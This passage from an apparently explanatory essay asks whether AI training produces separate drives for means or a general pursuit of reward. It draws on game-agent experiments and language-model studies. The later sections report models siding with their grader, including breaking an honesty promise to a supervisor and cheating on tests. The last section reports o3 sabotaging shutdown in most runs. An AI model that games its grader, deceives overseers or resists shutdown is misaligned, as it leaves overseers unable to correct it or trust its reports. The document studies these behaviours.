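A reward function can accidentally reward a means to an end. Companies often have a program learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples. But people choose things for what they lead to as well as for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will keep serving them, even though she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

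They prove that a common method of learning rewards can make this mistake. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each step by everything it will lead to. Given enough comparisons to cover every situation, the program learns a reward function that equals the value of each situation, apart from a constant. If people compare longer sequences of steps, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

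Their main example shows how harmful even a small mistake can be. An agent waits in an ordinary place until it gets a chance to move to a second place, where it loses 1 point per step. The second place is useful only because the agent can go on from there to a third, which gives it M points and sends it back to the start.

Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 98 steps. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward function gives the second place +1 instead of −1, it scores a full cycle at 0.21 per step and staying in the second place at 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

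Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it gives reward only for changes in a situation's score, whereas the agent receives the learned reward again on every step it spends in the second place. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains why adding up values like this makes no sense. A means gets its value from what it leads to, so the total may count the same good several times.

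The error is most serious when the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can stay with the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more realistic settings, though their proof covers only the simple example. Further training with such a reward function would not remove the agent's preference for the means, and would probably strengthen it.

### Which motives training might produce

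Shard theory, which Pope and the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed, reaches a conclusion much like the saved-computation argument's without relying on evolution. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in particular contexts.

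If AI training works in a similar way, the software agent might have one shard for backups and another for tidy code, each active when a file looks a certain way. Pope can therefore reject the comparison with evolution and still expect several motives, because shard theory explains them by learning within one lifetime. But a shard may not be a separate drive in the strict sense, since further learning could weaken it.

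In their behavioral selection model (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask instead which motives cause behaviour that training will strengthen. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that could each lead an agent to do as well as possible in training. The agent could pursue reward, or something close to it, as its final goal. It could have almost any long-term goal and seek reward so that it has influence after training. Or it could have a mixture of narrower motives that together happen to earn the most reward.

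All three could lead to the same behaviour during training. Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, a network whose goal is button presses behaves exactly like one whose goal is light.

The intended goal may be at a disadvantage in this competition because, if the reward function has a flaw, an agent that exploits it scores higher than one that does what its developers wanted. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the highest-scoring motives every time, since a network may never try the exploit and earlier training makes some motives more likely than others. The follow-up essay adds that the model leaves out reflection and culture, which might change an AI system's motives after training.

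John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests a different way to tell whether an agent values something only as a means. Someone who wants only a chocolate cake may not mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while fetching cocoa for the cake, they will take care not to break the eggs, because they still need them. When a goal serves a larger goal, the agent has to pursue it without ruining other things the larger goal needs. So if the software agent makes room for backups by deleting files it needs for its task, it probably doesn't value backups only as a means. This test works only if the agent knows it needs those files, since otherwise it could have deleted them by mistake.

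Wentworth hopes that AI systems whose goals were all of this kind would avoid getting in other people's way. He imagines restaurant chefs who keep the counter clear and tell one another where the eggs are. Raelifin, a commenter, replies that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that the same reasoning doesn't apply to people outside the restaurant. This is a serious objection to Wentworth's broader hope, but it doesn't affect the test with the eggs.

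### Three predictions

These positions suggest three possible results of training. The network might have several separate drives, a general pursuit of reward, or the intended goal with means worked out as needed. For the software agent, they predict different behaviour in unusual situations:

| Situation | Several drives | Pursuit of reward | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups are clearly useless and earn no points | Makes them anyway | Stops | Stops |
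| Backups are useless to the user but earn points | Makes them | Makes them | Stops |
| The agent can change its own score | Mostly carries on as usual | Changes it | Leaves it alone |
| A new task needs an unfamiliar means | May neglect it | Uses it if it raises the score | Uses it if it helps the user |

The first row is the persistence test, which researchers can apply to game agents that collect surplus keys. As with the squirrel and the thieves, the test works only if the agent could tell that the means had become useless. The second row can't distinguish drives from the pursuit of reward. An agent that seeks influence for some later purpose is harder to classify, because it would do whatever it expected to bring the most influence.

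More varied training should weaken separate drives, but only if the things those drives aim at help in some tasks and not in others. A thousand programming projects in which backups always help put no pressure on the network to distinguish backups from success. A hundred projects would weaken a drive for backups more if backups were useless in twenty of them. This kind of variety raises u in the earlier inequality, which makes checking more worthwhile.

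Variety should also encourage planning in general. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which N kinds of task each need a completely different policy. Training has a total of P units of search to spend. It can use them to tune a policy for each task or to build a planner that does x units of search on whatever task it meets. If building that planner costs f(x), the search devoted to each task is

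(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 kinds of task, the best planner does 1 unit of search. With 20 it does 10, and with 200 it does 100, which leaves nothing for tuning separate policies. These numbers are invented, but the reason for the trend doesn't depend on them. Training has to divide its tuning among all the tasks, while a planner can use its full ability on each one.

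This model doesn't predict which goal the planner will pursue. Varied tasks can separate backups from reward, but separating reward from the intended goal is much harder, because training strengthens whatever earns reward in every task. If the reward function has the same flaw throughout, more tasks of the same kind won't correct it. Very varied training might therefore replace several drives with a general pursuit of reward. Training is more likely to produce the intended goal if the reward function has few flaws and the network has already learned what that goal is from earlier training.

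More computation during training should also weaken separate drives, because it lowers c, the effort needed to check whether a means is useful. Similarly, the bird that could plan eight steps ahead gained nothing from an added reward. With very little computation, a network may have only reflexes and no ability to plan, so separate drives seem most likely with a moderate amount. Extra computation after training has a less predictable effect. An agent with more time to reason might notice that its backups are useless, or it might find better ways to make them.

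## Keys and chests: game agents that kept collecting a means

The software agent with its needless backups is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents on games in which one object is useful only for getting another. In the earliest of these experiments, described in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. An agent picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

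The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. After training an agent, the researchers moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach them while chests stayed shut.

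Koch and colleagues don't report the number of surplus keys or how often the agent chased the display. They do show that its average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but that gap doesn't measure a preference for keys, because chests are scarcer in the test mazes and even a perfect player would need longer to reach them. The evidence for the preference comes from watching the agent play.

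AI researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, a trained system competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Koch and colleagues produced it in other games too. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when it was later placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end. But the end of the level was never a means to the coin, and of their games only the one with keys resembles a squirrel and its nuts.

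### Why training favoured keys

If we ignore time, the rule of the game is

chests opened = keys collected or chests available, whichever is smaller

In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, each key the agent picks up lets it open one more chest, so a network that values keys for themselves loses almost no reward as long as it also visits chests. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first 5 keys the agent picks up are useful, but the training mazes never rewarded the network for telling useful keys from surplus ones.

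Koch and colleagues list several things that make a network more likely to learn a particular proxy, such as the proxy being simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or more frequent. Frequency doesn't explain the key collecting very well, because each key opened one chest, so an agent that played well picked up about as many keys as it opened chests. Scarcity seems a better explanation, since the next key was always harder to find than the next chest in the training mazes.

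Collecting a surplus key also reduces the agent's reward very little, unless the agent runs out of time. The agent discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 20 steps takes about 2 percent off the reward for the next chest, and a detour of 50 steps about 5 percent. Even if a few training mazes had contained surplus keys, training would have had only a weak signal against collecting them.

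### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which shields become useless partway through. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If it has a shield when it is caught, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields but gets no points for picking them up. It should therefore concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

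The researchers trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then tested all of them on games of 200. Some monsters nearly always remain during the first 25 steps, but later in the game trained agents have often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step games kept gathering shields even then, and ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step games. Those trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

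The effect was partial, since the short-game agents still ate apples. Shah and colleagues place them between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". The result is fairly reliable because the researchers trained ten agents separately for each game length, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight.

Shah and colleagues say the longer games fixed the problem because they were more varied, with some stretches without monsters. That is probably right, but the agents trained on short games had also never played beyond step 25. Starting those agents in a grid without monsters would separate the two explanations. They also had little chance to learn that destroyed monsters never come back. If new ones had sometimes appeared, collecting spare shields would have been sensible.

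In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent had much better evidence that its means had failed. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, an expert partner often visited them in the right order, so the agent could find out the order by following the partner. The researchers then swapped the expert for a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it anyway, repeatedly losing points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its own recent rewards, so it had evidence at every step that something was wrong. But no partner had ever been wrong in training, so the network had never had to learn that a run of penalties could mean its partner was wrong. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, whereas the maze and monster examples were built to produce failures.

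### How many levels with surplus keys are enough?

If the problem is that training never includes useless keys, adding some should help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many are needed. They rebuilt the key game on a 13 by 13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had a surplus of keys, with 10 keys and 3 chests. The game ended when the agent had opened three chests or after 128 steps. The researchers varied the share of surplus-key levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no surplus-key levels and with only surplus-key levels.

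With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents did badly on the test levels until the share reached about 10 percent. A game with a mouse and cheese, where the cheese was usually in one corner, needed about the same share. A variant in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed only 1 percent, and in CoinRun, Koch and colleagues had found that moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough. A mouse that goes to the wrong corner can lose the whole reward, yet the corner game also needed 10 percent, so the small loss from a wasted key can't fully explain why the key game needs a larger share.

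The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to make training look for the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The shortfall on a level is its regret:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

Suppose an agent misses one of the three chests whenever it chases surplus keys. If one level in a hundred has surplus keys, the preference lowers the average score by only 0.01 chests per level, which training can easily fail to correct. A program that selects the levels with the highest regret will give the agent many more levels where it misses a chest. The ideal version, called minimax regret, trains the agent to minimize its largest regret over all possible levels.

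Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results for training that stops a small distance short of the optimum, since training never reaches it exactly. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the share of levels that expose the proxy is no bigger than that distance, an agent can pursue the proxy on every level and still count as well trained on average. An agent equally close to the minimax optimum can't do this, because it must be nearly optimal on every mix of levels. The proof assumes that training can find the levels that expose the proxy and that the reward is correct in them.

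In practice a program has to search for those levels, and it needs to know the best possible score on each. The most flexible search they tried, called ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes small changes to them. These are the results on the key game:

| Training | Performance when keys are plentiful |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random levels | Poor until about 10% of training levels have surplus keys |
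| ACCEL, best score estimated from past play | Worse than ordinary training |
| ACCEL, best score calculated exactly | Good at every share tested above zero |

The estimate of the best possible score was the highest score the agent had ever reached on the level. With only three chests in the maze, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so the estimate stays low and the level appears to leave little room for improvement. The search then skips the levels that would be most useful. This is a serious practical limit, because nobody can calculate the best possible score outside a simple game.

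Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the key collecting that Koch and colleagues had only described. They recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, reasoning that more than three in a level with three chests suggests too much interest in keys. Agents that scored badly on the surplus-key levels tended to carry more. However, an agent that has trouble finding chests will also have unspent keys, and it may pick up others just because they lie in its path. The average for a mouse moving at random would have been a useful comparison.

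Agents trained only on levels with plenty of keys did poorly when keys were scarce. They may have learned a way of playing that suited the supply of keys in their training levels, much as the agents in the original experiment did, rather than a general rule about how many keys are worth having.

### A drive, a habit or a misread cue?

If we count training as the key collector's lifetime, its liking for keys fails the test of early appearance, because the agent acquired it in mazes where keys led to reward. We could instead treat training as the counterpart of evolution and each test maze as a life. On that view the liking is present from the first step, but so is everything else the agent can do.

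The key-collecting agent appears to pass the test of persistence because it collects keys that can't open anything, but the test is fair only if the agent could have detected the change. Its weights were frozen, so it couldn't learn that things had changed, and it had no memory and saw one picture at a time. Each picture did show the remaining keys, the remaining chests and the keys in hand, which was enough to show that another key was useless, but training had never required the agent to use that information. The agent that followed a bad partner is stronger evidence of persistence, because its input included the penalties themselves.

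The best evidence of what triggered the agent's approach is that it tried to pick up the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which it already had. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would not do this. It seems that anything key-shaped could trigger the approach, whatever the state of the chests. The agent did sometimes misread a cue, then, but that can't explain why it collected surplus keys in the maze. Those keys were real, and the agent behaved as if it still needed them. Coal tits that hide bitter nuts may eat them later, whereas the agent had no use for the extra keys.

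A habit, in the sense of a fixed series of movements, doesn't explain the behavior either, because the agents found their way to keys in mazes they had never seen. They might still have been following a simple rule, such as "go to the nearest key", which would be closer to a reflex than to a drive. To meet Philip Teitelbaum's criterion, an agent would have to learn a new action to get keys, which a network with frozen weights and no memory can't do.

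Neither of the early papers claims to have found a drive. Koch and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that an agent has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it does. Shah and colleagues add that a goal in their sense need not be represented anywhere inside the network.

Looking inside the network could narrow down the possible explanations. For a CoinRun agent, Koch and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel on the screen affected the network's estimate of future reward. The wall at the end of the level had a large effect, but the coin did only occasionally. They conclude only that the wall seems to matter more to the agent than the coin. They did not do this analysis for the key collector. If its estimate rose with every key in view, however few chests were left, that would be good evidence that the network had stored the value of keys separately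 from their use.

They also describe a way to tell a goal from a reflex by behaviour alone, by comparing how well two explanations predict a path. The first is that an agent is heading for a particular square but sometimes takes a random step. The second is that the path comes from a device whose next move depends only on the kind of square in front of it. They set this up for artificial paths in an empty grid. Applying it to the key mazes would be harder, because the goal would have to be a whole set of keys.

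So far, the evidence supports only a learned preference that persists because the weights are frozen, like the one for needless backups. Further training should gradually remove it. The 2025 results suggest this, since agents that saw enough levels with surplus keys in training played those levels well.

### Was computation ever the limit?

If agents value keys directly because doing so saves computation, a network with more computation should be less inclined to do it. None of these three studies varied how much computation the agent had for choosing its moves. Koch and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be less prone to the problem when the true reward is hard to predict, but they didn't try different sizes on the key game. Shah and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did train for longer, but that gives a network more practice, not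 more computation for each move. They tried it only in the game with the dish, where up to 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped slightly.

A lack of computation probably doesn't explain the surplus keys either. To see that a fourth key is useless, an agent only has to count the keys in hand and the chests left. Playing the key game perfectly is much harder. To find the best possible score on one level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. The agents collected surplus keys because their training gave them little or no reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

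A proper test would resemble the experiment by Sorg and colleagues, who let a simulated bird plan from zero to nine steps ahead. Researchers could fix the share of surplus-key levels at, say, 5 percent and train networks of different sizes, or let some plan for longer before each move. If the argument is right, the agents with more computation should collect fewer useless keys even though all had the same experience.

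### How small a mistake in the reward is enough

A surplus key costs little partly because an agent can pick it up only once. Valuing a means can be far more expensive if the agent can enjoy it again and again. In the three-place example by Marklund and colleagues, the agent settled permanently in a place that cost it a point per step. The chances of moving between the places show how small a mistake can cause this:

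| Place | True reward per step | If the agent chooses "move" | If it chooses "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common place | 0 | Reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the end | Remains |
| End | M | Returns to the common place | Returns to the common place |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, so that getting from the common place to the means takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose that the reward function wrongly gives the agent x points for each step at the means. If the agent leaves, it will be away for 101 steps on average and earn 100 points before it gets back. Staying is therefore better, according to the faulty reward, whenever

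x > M / (average wait + 1) = 100/101, or about 0.99

| Reward given for each step at the means | Best policy under that reward | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | Keep moving | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | Keep moving | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | Stay at the means forever | −1 |
| 5 | Stay at the means forever | −1 |

The mistake does no harm until it crosses the threshold, and then the agent does as badly as possible. A reward of 1.1 for the means is only about a hundredth of the reward for the end. Marklund and colleagues use a reward of M/20 as their example, which traps the agent whenever the average wait is longer than 19 steps.

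Rewards learned from people's choices can easily cross the threshold, because a program that learns from comparisons of single steps mistakes the value of each place for its reward. In the example, the program would learn rewards of roughly 0 for the common place, 97 for the means and 99 for the end. The means is worth almost as much as the end because the end is only one step away. An agent with those rewards gets 97 points per step for staying at the means and only about 2 per step for going round.

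The mixture learned from longer sequences is less extreme but may not be safer. With these numbers, a reward function that is 97 percent true reward and 3 percent value gives the means about 1.9 points per step, well over the threshold. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, will trap the agent if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

Real people don't know the exact value of every situation, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real cases. But they describe a very similar case from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it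 for being close to success, and finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

People's judgements don't always have this effect. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues on reward functions that score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. In the three-place example, staying at the means would then score about −2 per step and moving on would score 0, so the agent would keep moving. Exact scores leave the best policy unchanged, but agents did poorly when Knox and colleagues trained them on learned approximations.

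## Language models: do they pursue a means that has stopped paying?

The game agents that collected useless keys learned only by playing for reward. A language model learns first from human writing, which is full of people who save money, explore, compete for rank and try to stay alive. Companies then usually train it on examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning.

If a language model seems to want something, there are three possible explanations. It may be imitating people, who have drives. Reinforcement may have strengthened the want because it helped the model score well. Or the model may have no lasting want and have worked out that the thing would help with its current task. Only a reinforced want is a real counterpart to the drives that selection gave animals, since an imitated one is a by-product of selection on humans.

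A few changes to an experiment can help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Imitated | Reinforced | Reasoned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model from before reinforcement | Already there | Absent or weaker | There if the model reasons well enough |
| Give the object a meaningless name | Fades | May survive if the object does the same job as in training | Survives |
| State clearly that the object is useless | May survive | May survive | Stops |

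The explanations can also combine, because reinforcement can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Habits learned from human writing therefore start with an advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that what a model tries during training determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

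### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something close to a language-model version of the key mazes. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a small grid one square at a time and had to reach a goal square within 30 moves. It could see the whole grid as text, with K for a key and D for a door, and its instructions explained both symbols. It picked up the key automatically if it stepped on the key's square.

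In 100 runs with a locked door in the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In another 100 runs there was no door, so the key did nothing. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of these runs, but picked up the key in 17 percent. It made few wrong moves, and 75 percent of them took it closer to the key.

The researchers also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in matching grids without a key.

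Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the instructions was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The agent's attraction to the key would then be mostly imitated. This is plausible, and renaming the key would be an easy way to test it. If the agent walked past a useless "blicket" but still went for a useless "key", the attraction would be coming from the word.

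The numbers are less striking than they first look. The 17 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent that ignored the key would still sometimes step on its square. In an open grid, roughly half of all random moves bring the agent nearer to any given square, so the baseline for the 75 percent is about 50 percent. The drop in success with two routes is only four points in about 100 pairs of runs, which could easily be chance. The preference for the route with the key is more convincing, although the agent lost nothing by taking that route.

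The agent may also have misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to decode the model's map of the agent, the goal and the walls from its internal activity. In mazes without keys, an average of 57.9 percent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Some of the detours to the key may have been mistakes of this kind.

Even taken at face value, this result shows weak persistence. The agent left the key alone in 83 percent of the runs without a door, while the game agents went out of their way to collect every key in the maze.

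### Habits that reinforcement drops and habits it keeps

*PRIOR* (2026) gives an example of reinforcement removing a habit. Three copies of a model first learned from examples that made few, a moderate number or many calls to tools, which are outside programs that a model can use while it works. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome. Afterwards they looked like this:

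| Tool calls in the examples | Few | Moderate | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model starts using a tool | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Calls once it has started | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy with tools available | 67.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% |

The model with the most tool-heavy examples almost stopped using tools. But when it did use one, it still made about six calls. That may be because so few of these attempts remained that training could hardly correct them. The software agent had the same problem, because it rarely skipped a backup.

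*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trains a model on a task where it has to give up a rule after the rule has failed. The training method compares groups of attempts at the same problem. When too few of these groups were successful, training only strengthened the model's old habit. Above a threshold, the model learned to switch, and it did so for different rules. A first look at OLMo-3-7B, a publicly available model, found that a single failure changed its behavior less when its initial leaning toward the rule was stronger. Later training made it switch more readily. A model's persistence with a failed means can evidently arise before reinforcement learning, and enough of the right reinforcement can reduce it.

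Borrowing from evolutionary biology, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out when a trait that nobody rewards will spread. They treat a model's possible responses as a population. Let s be how much of the trait a response shows, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. For a trait that is visible in the response itself,

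change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive when responses with more of the trait gain more probability than the others. It is the first term of the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how selection changes a population. The second term covers cases where the trait score of a given response changes during training, which can happen when researchers measure something inside the network.

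Suppose the software agent makes a backup in 40 percent of its attempts. Three-quarters of those attempts succeed, compared with a third of the rest, so half of all attempts succeed. A training step then multiplies the probability of every success by 1.2 and of every failure by 0.8. The new share of attempts with a backup is

(0.30 × 1.2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 0.44

The rise of 0.04 is the covariance. Backups have spread although the reward function never checks for them.

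Now suppose that backups become useless but do no harm, so that half of the attempts succeed with or without one. The new share is (0.20 × 1.2) + (0.20 × 0.8) = 0.40, the same as before. So this kind of training removes habits that make success less likely, but it doesn't remove a habit just because it has stopped helping. The squirrel's estimate fell to zero because it tracked the benefit of burying a nut, whereas this training only compares attempts with one another.

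Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model, and the equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes over 100 training steps. Following a suggestion is a means to the right answer that fails when the suggestion is wrong, so this is nearly a test of whether the model persists with a means that no longer works. In a simpler simulation with 8,192 possible pairs of question and answer, traits correlated with reward grew and traits correlated with failure shrank, although the reward function stayed the same.

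*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to forecast what reinforcement will do to a model. For each batch of training attempts, the push toward a behavior is

push = learning constant × share of attempts that show it × its average advantage

A behavior's advantage is how much higher attempts with that behavior score than the alternatives. A behavior that appears in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one that appears in a twentieth of attempts with an advantage of 1. A common human habit that helps only slightly could therefore spread as fast as a rare strategy that helps a lot. According to the report, starting frequency and advantage together predict the changes better than starting frequency alone.

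### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two.

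The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides, that described a fictional world. In one version of that world, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the opposite style. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured which style each used. Some variants of the experiment replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law.

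If the instructions had simply stated the grader's preference, a model might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. In one transcript, a model decided that a stated grader preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

The documents also had to describe two opposed preferences. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. It was therefore impossible to tell from a model's change of style whom it was trying to please.

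To score the results, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is how often the model shows the behavior:

gap = log-odds when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

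They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the results changed fairly little or not at all.

The clearest result comes from a task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. This is how often it broke the promise, along with the gaps that follow from those rates:

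| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing, not honesty, roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by nearly 70. However, both versions of the documents lowered the early copy's rate of promise-breaking well below its previous level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the rows is therefore more informative than either row alone.

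This looks more like one general pursuit than many separate drives. If training had given the late copy a drive to finish tasks, it should have kept breaking the promise even when the grader preferred honesty. It mostly stopped, even though OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished in that version. Finishing seems to have been a means to a good score, and the model largely dropped it once the score no longer depended on it. The coding styles also suggest this. There is no obvious reason to expect one model to have separate drives for double quotes and single quotes, but a model that tracks the grader will use whichever the grader prefers.

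Training a model to cheat on tests for a higher score strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with a version trained this way. The average shift toward the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

There is also some evidence about the mechanism. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation related to its grader. Pushing the network's activity against this representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Like the brain injections that made hamsters hoard, this shows that the mechanism influences the behavior rather than merely accompanying it.

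But a pursuit of grader approval could itself be a kind of drive. The model might want approval for its own sake, or might seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish these. They also point out that a model may have two narrower pursuits, attending to graders in coding tasks and to users' satisfaction in ordinary chat. Their tests removed the grader's approval from one behavior at a time. They didn't test what the model does when it is sure that no grader exists, where seeking approval would gain it nothing.

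### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have tried to explain such trends mathematically. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on different models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

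*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a separate toy model, shows one way this could happen. In the model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a rule of thumb for that environment. Whichever does better becomes more common, and each improves with use. Learning in one environment also carries over to similar ones. The essay's main result requires reasoning about reward to have some advantage in skill and to carry over at least as well as the rules of thumb.

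To see the effect of fixed computation, suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts, divided equally among its environments, and each attempt trains both a rule of thumb and the general strategy. The rule of thumb helps only in the environment where the model learned it. The attempt also improves the general strategy in other environments, but only a fifth as much as in the one where it was made.

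| Number of environments | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice behind each rule of thumb | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Practice behind the general strategy in each environment | 1,000 | 280 | 208 |

Neither strategy has an advantage when there is one training environment, but with 100, the general strategy has had about 20 times as much effective practice as the other. In the essay's simulations, reasoning about reward could win even if it started out very rare, as long as training was varied enough.

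Commenters on the essay raised two good objections. A drive tied to a particular context might make the best strategy there more obvious and so easier to learn. Reasoning about reward also takes effort, which would be wasted if the model still needed all the local skills to act on its conclusions. The toy model leaves out that effort and treats the two sets of skills as unrelated. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and wants experiments on small language models before anyone takes the details seriously.

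A strategy that works everywhere also need not be seeking reward. According to the essay, the same reasoning applies to seeking power as a means, if power helps in enough of the training environments. It should also apply to gathering information or saving resources. Varied training could then weaken a desire for keys but strengthen broad drives much like those of animals. Seeking reward has one advantage over these drives, because by definition it works in every training environment. How much that matters depends on how often the broad means fail. The o3 results can't settle this because they come from a single training run, and nobody tested the effect of making the training more or less varied.

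### Resisting shutdown

Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so self-preservation is an obvious candidate for a separate drive. In 2025 Palisade Research gave the language model o3 a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer would soon shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

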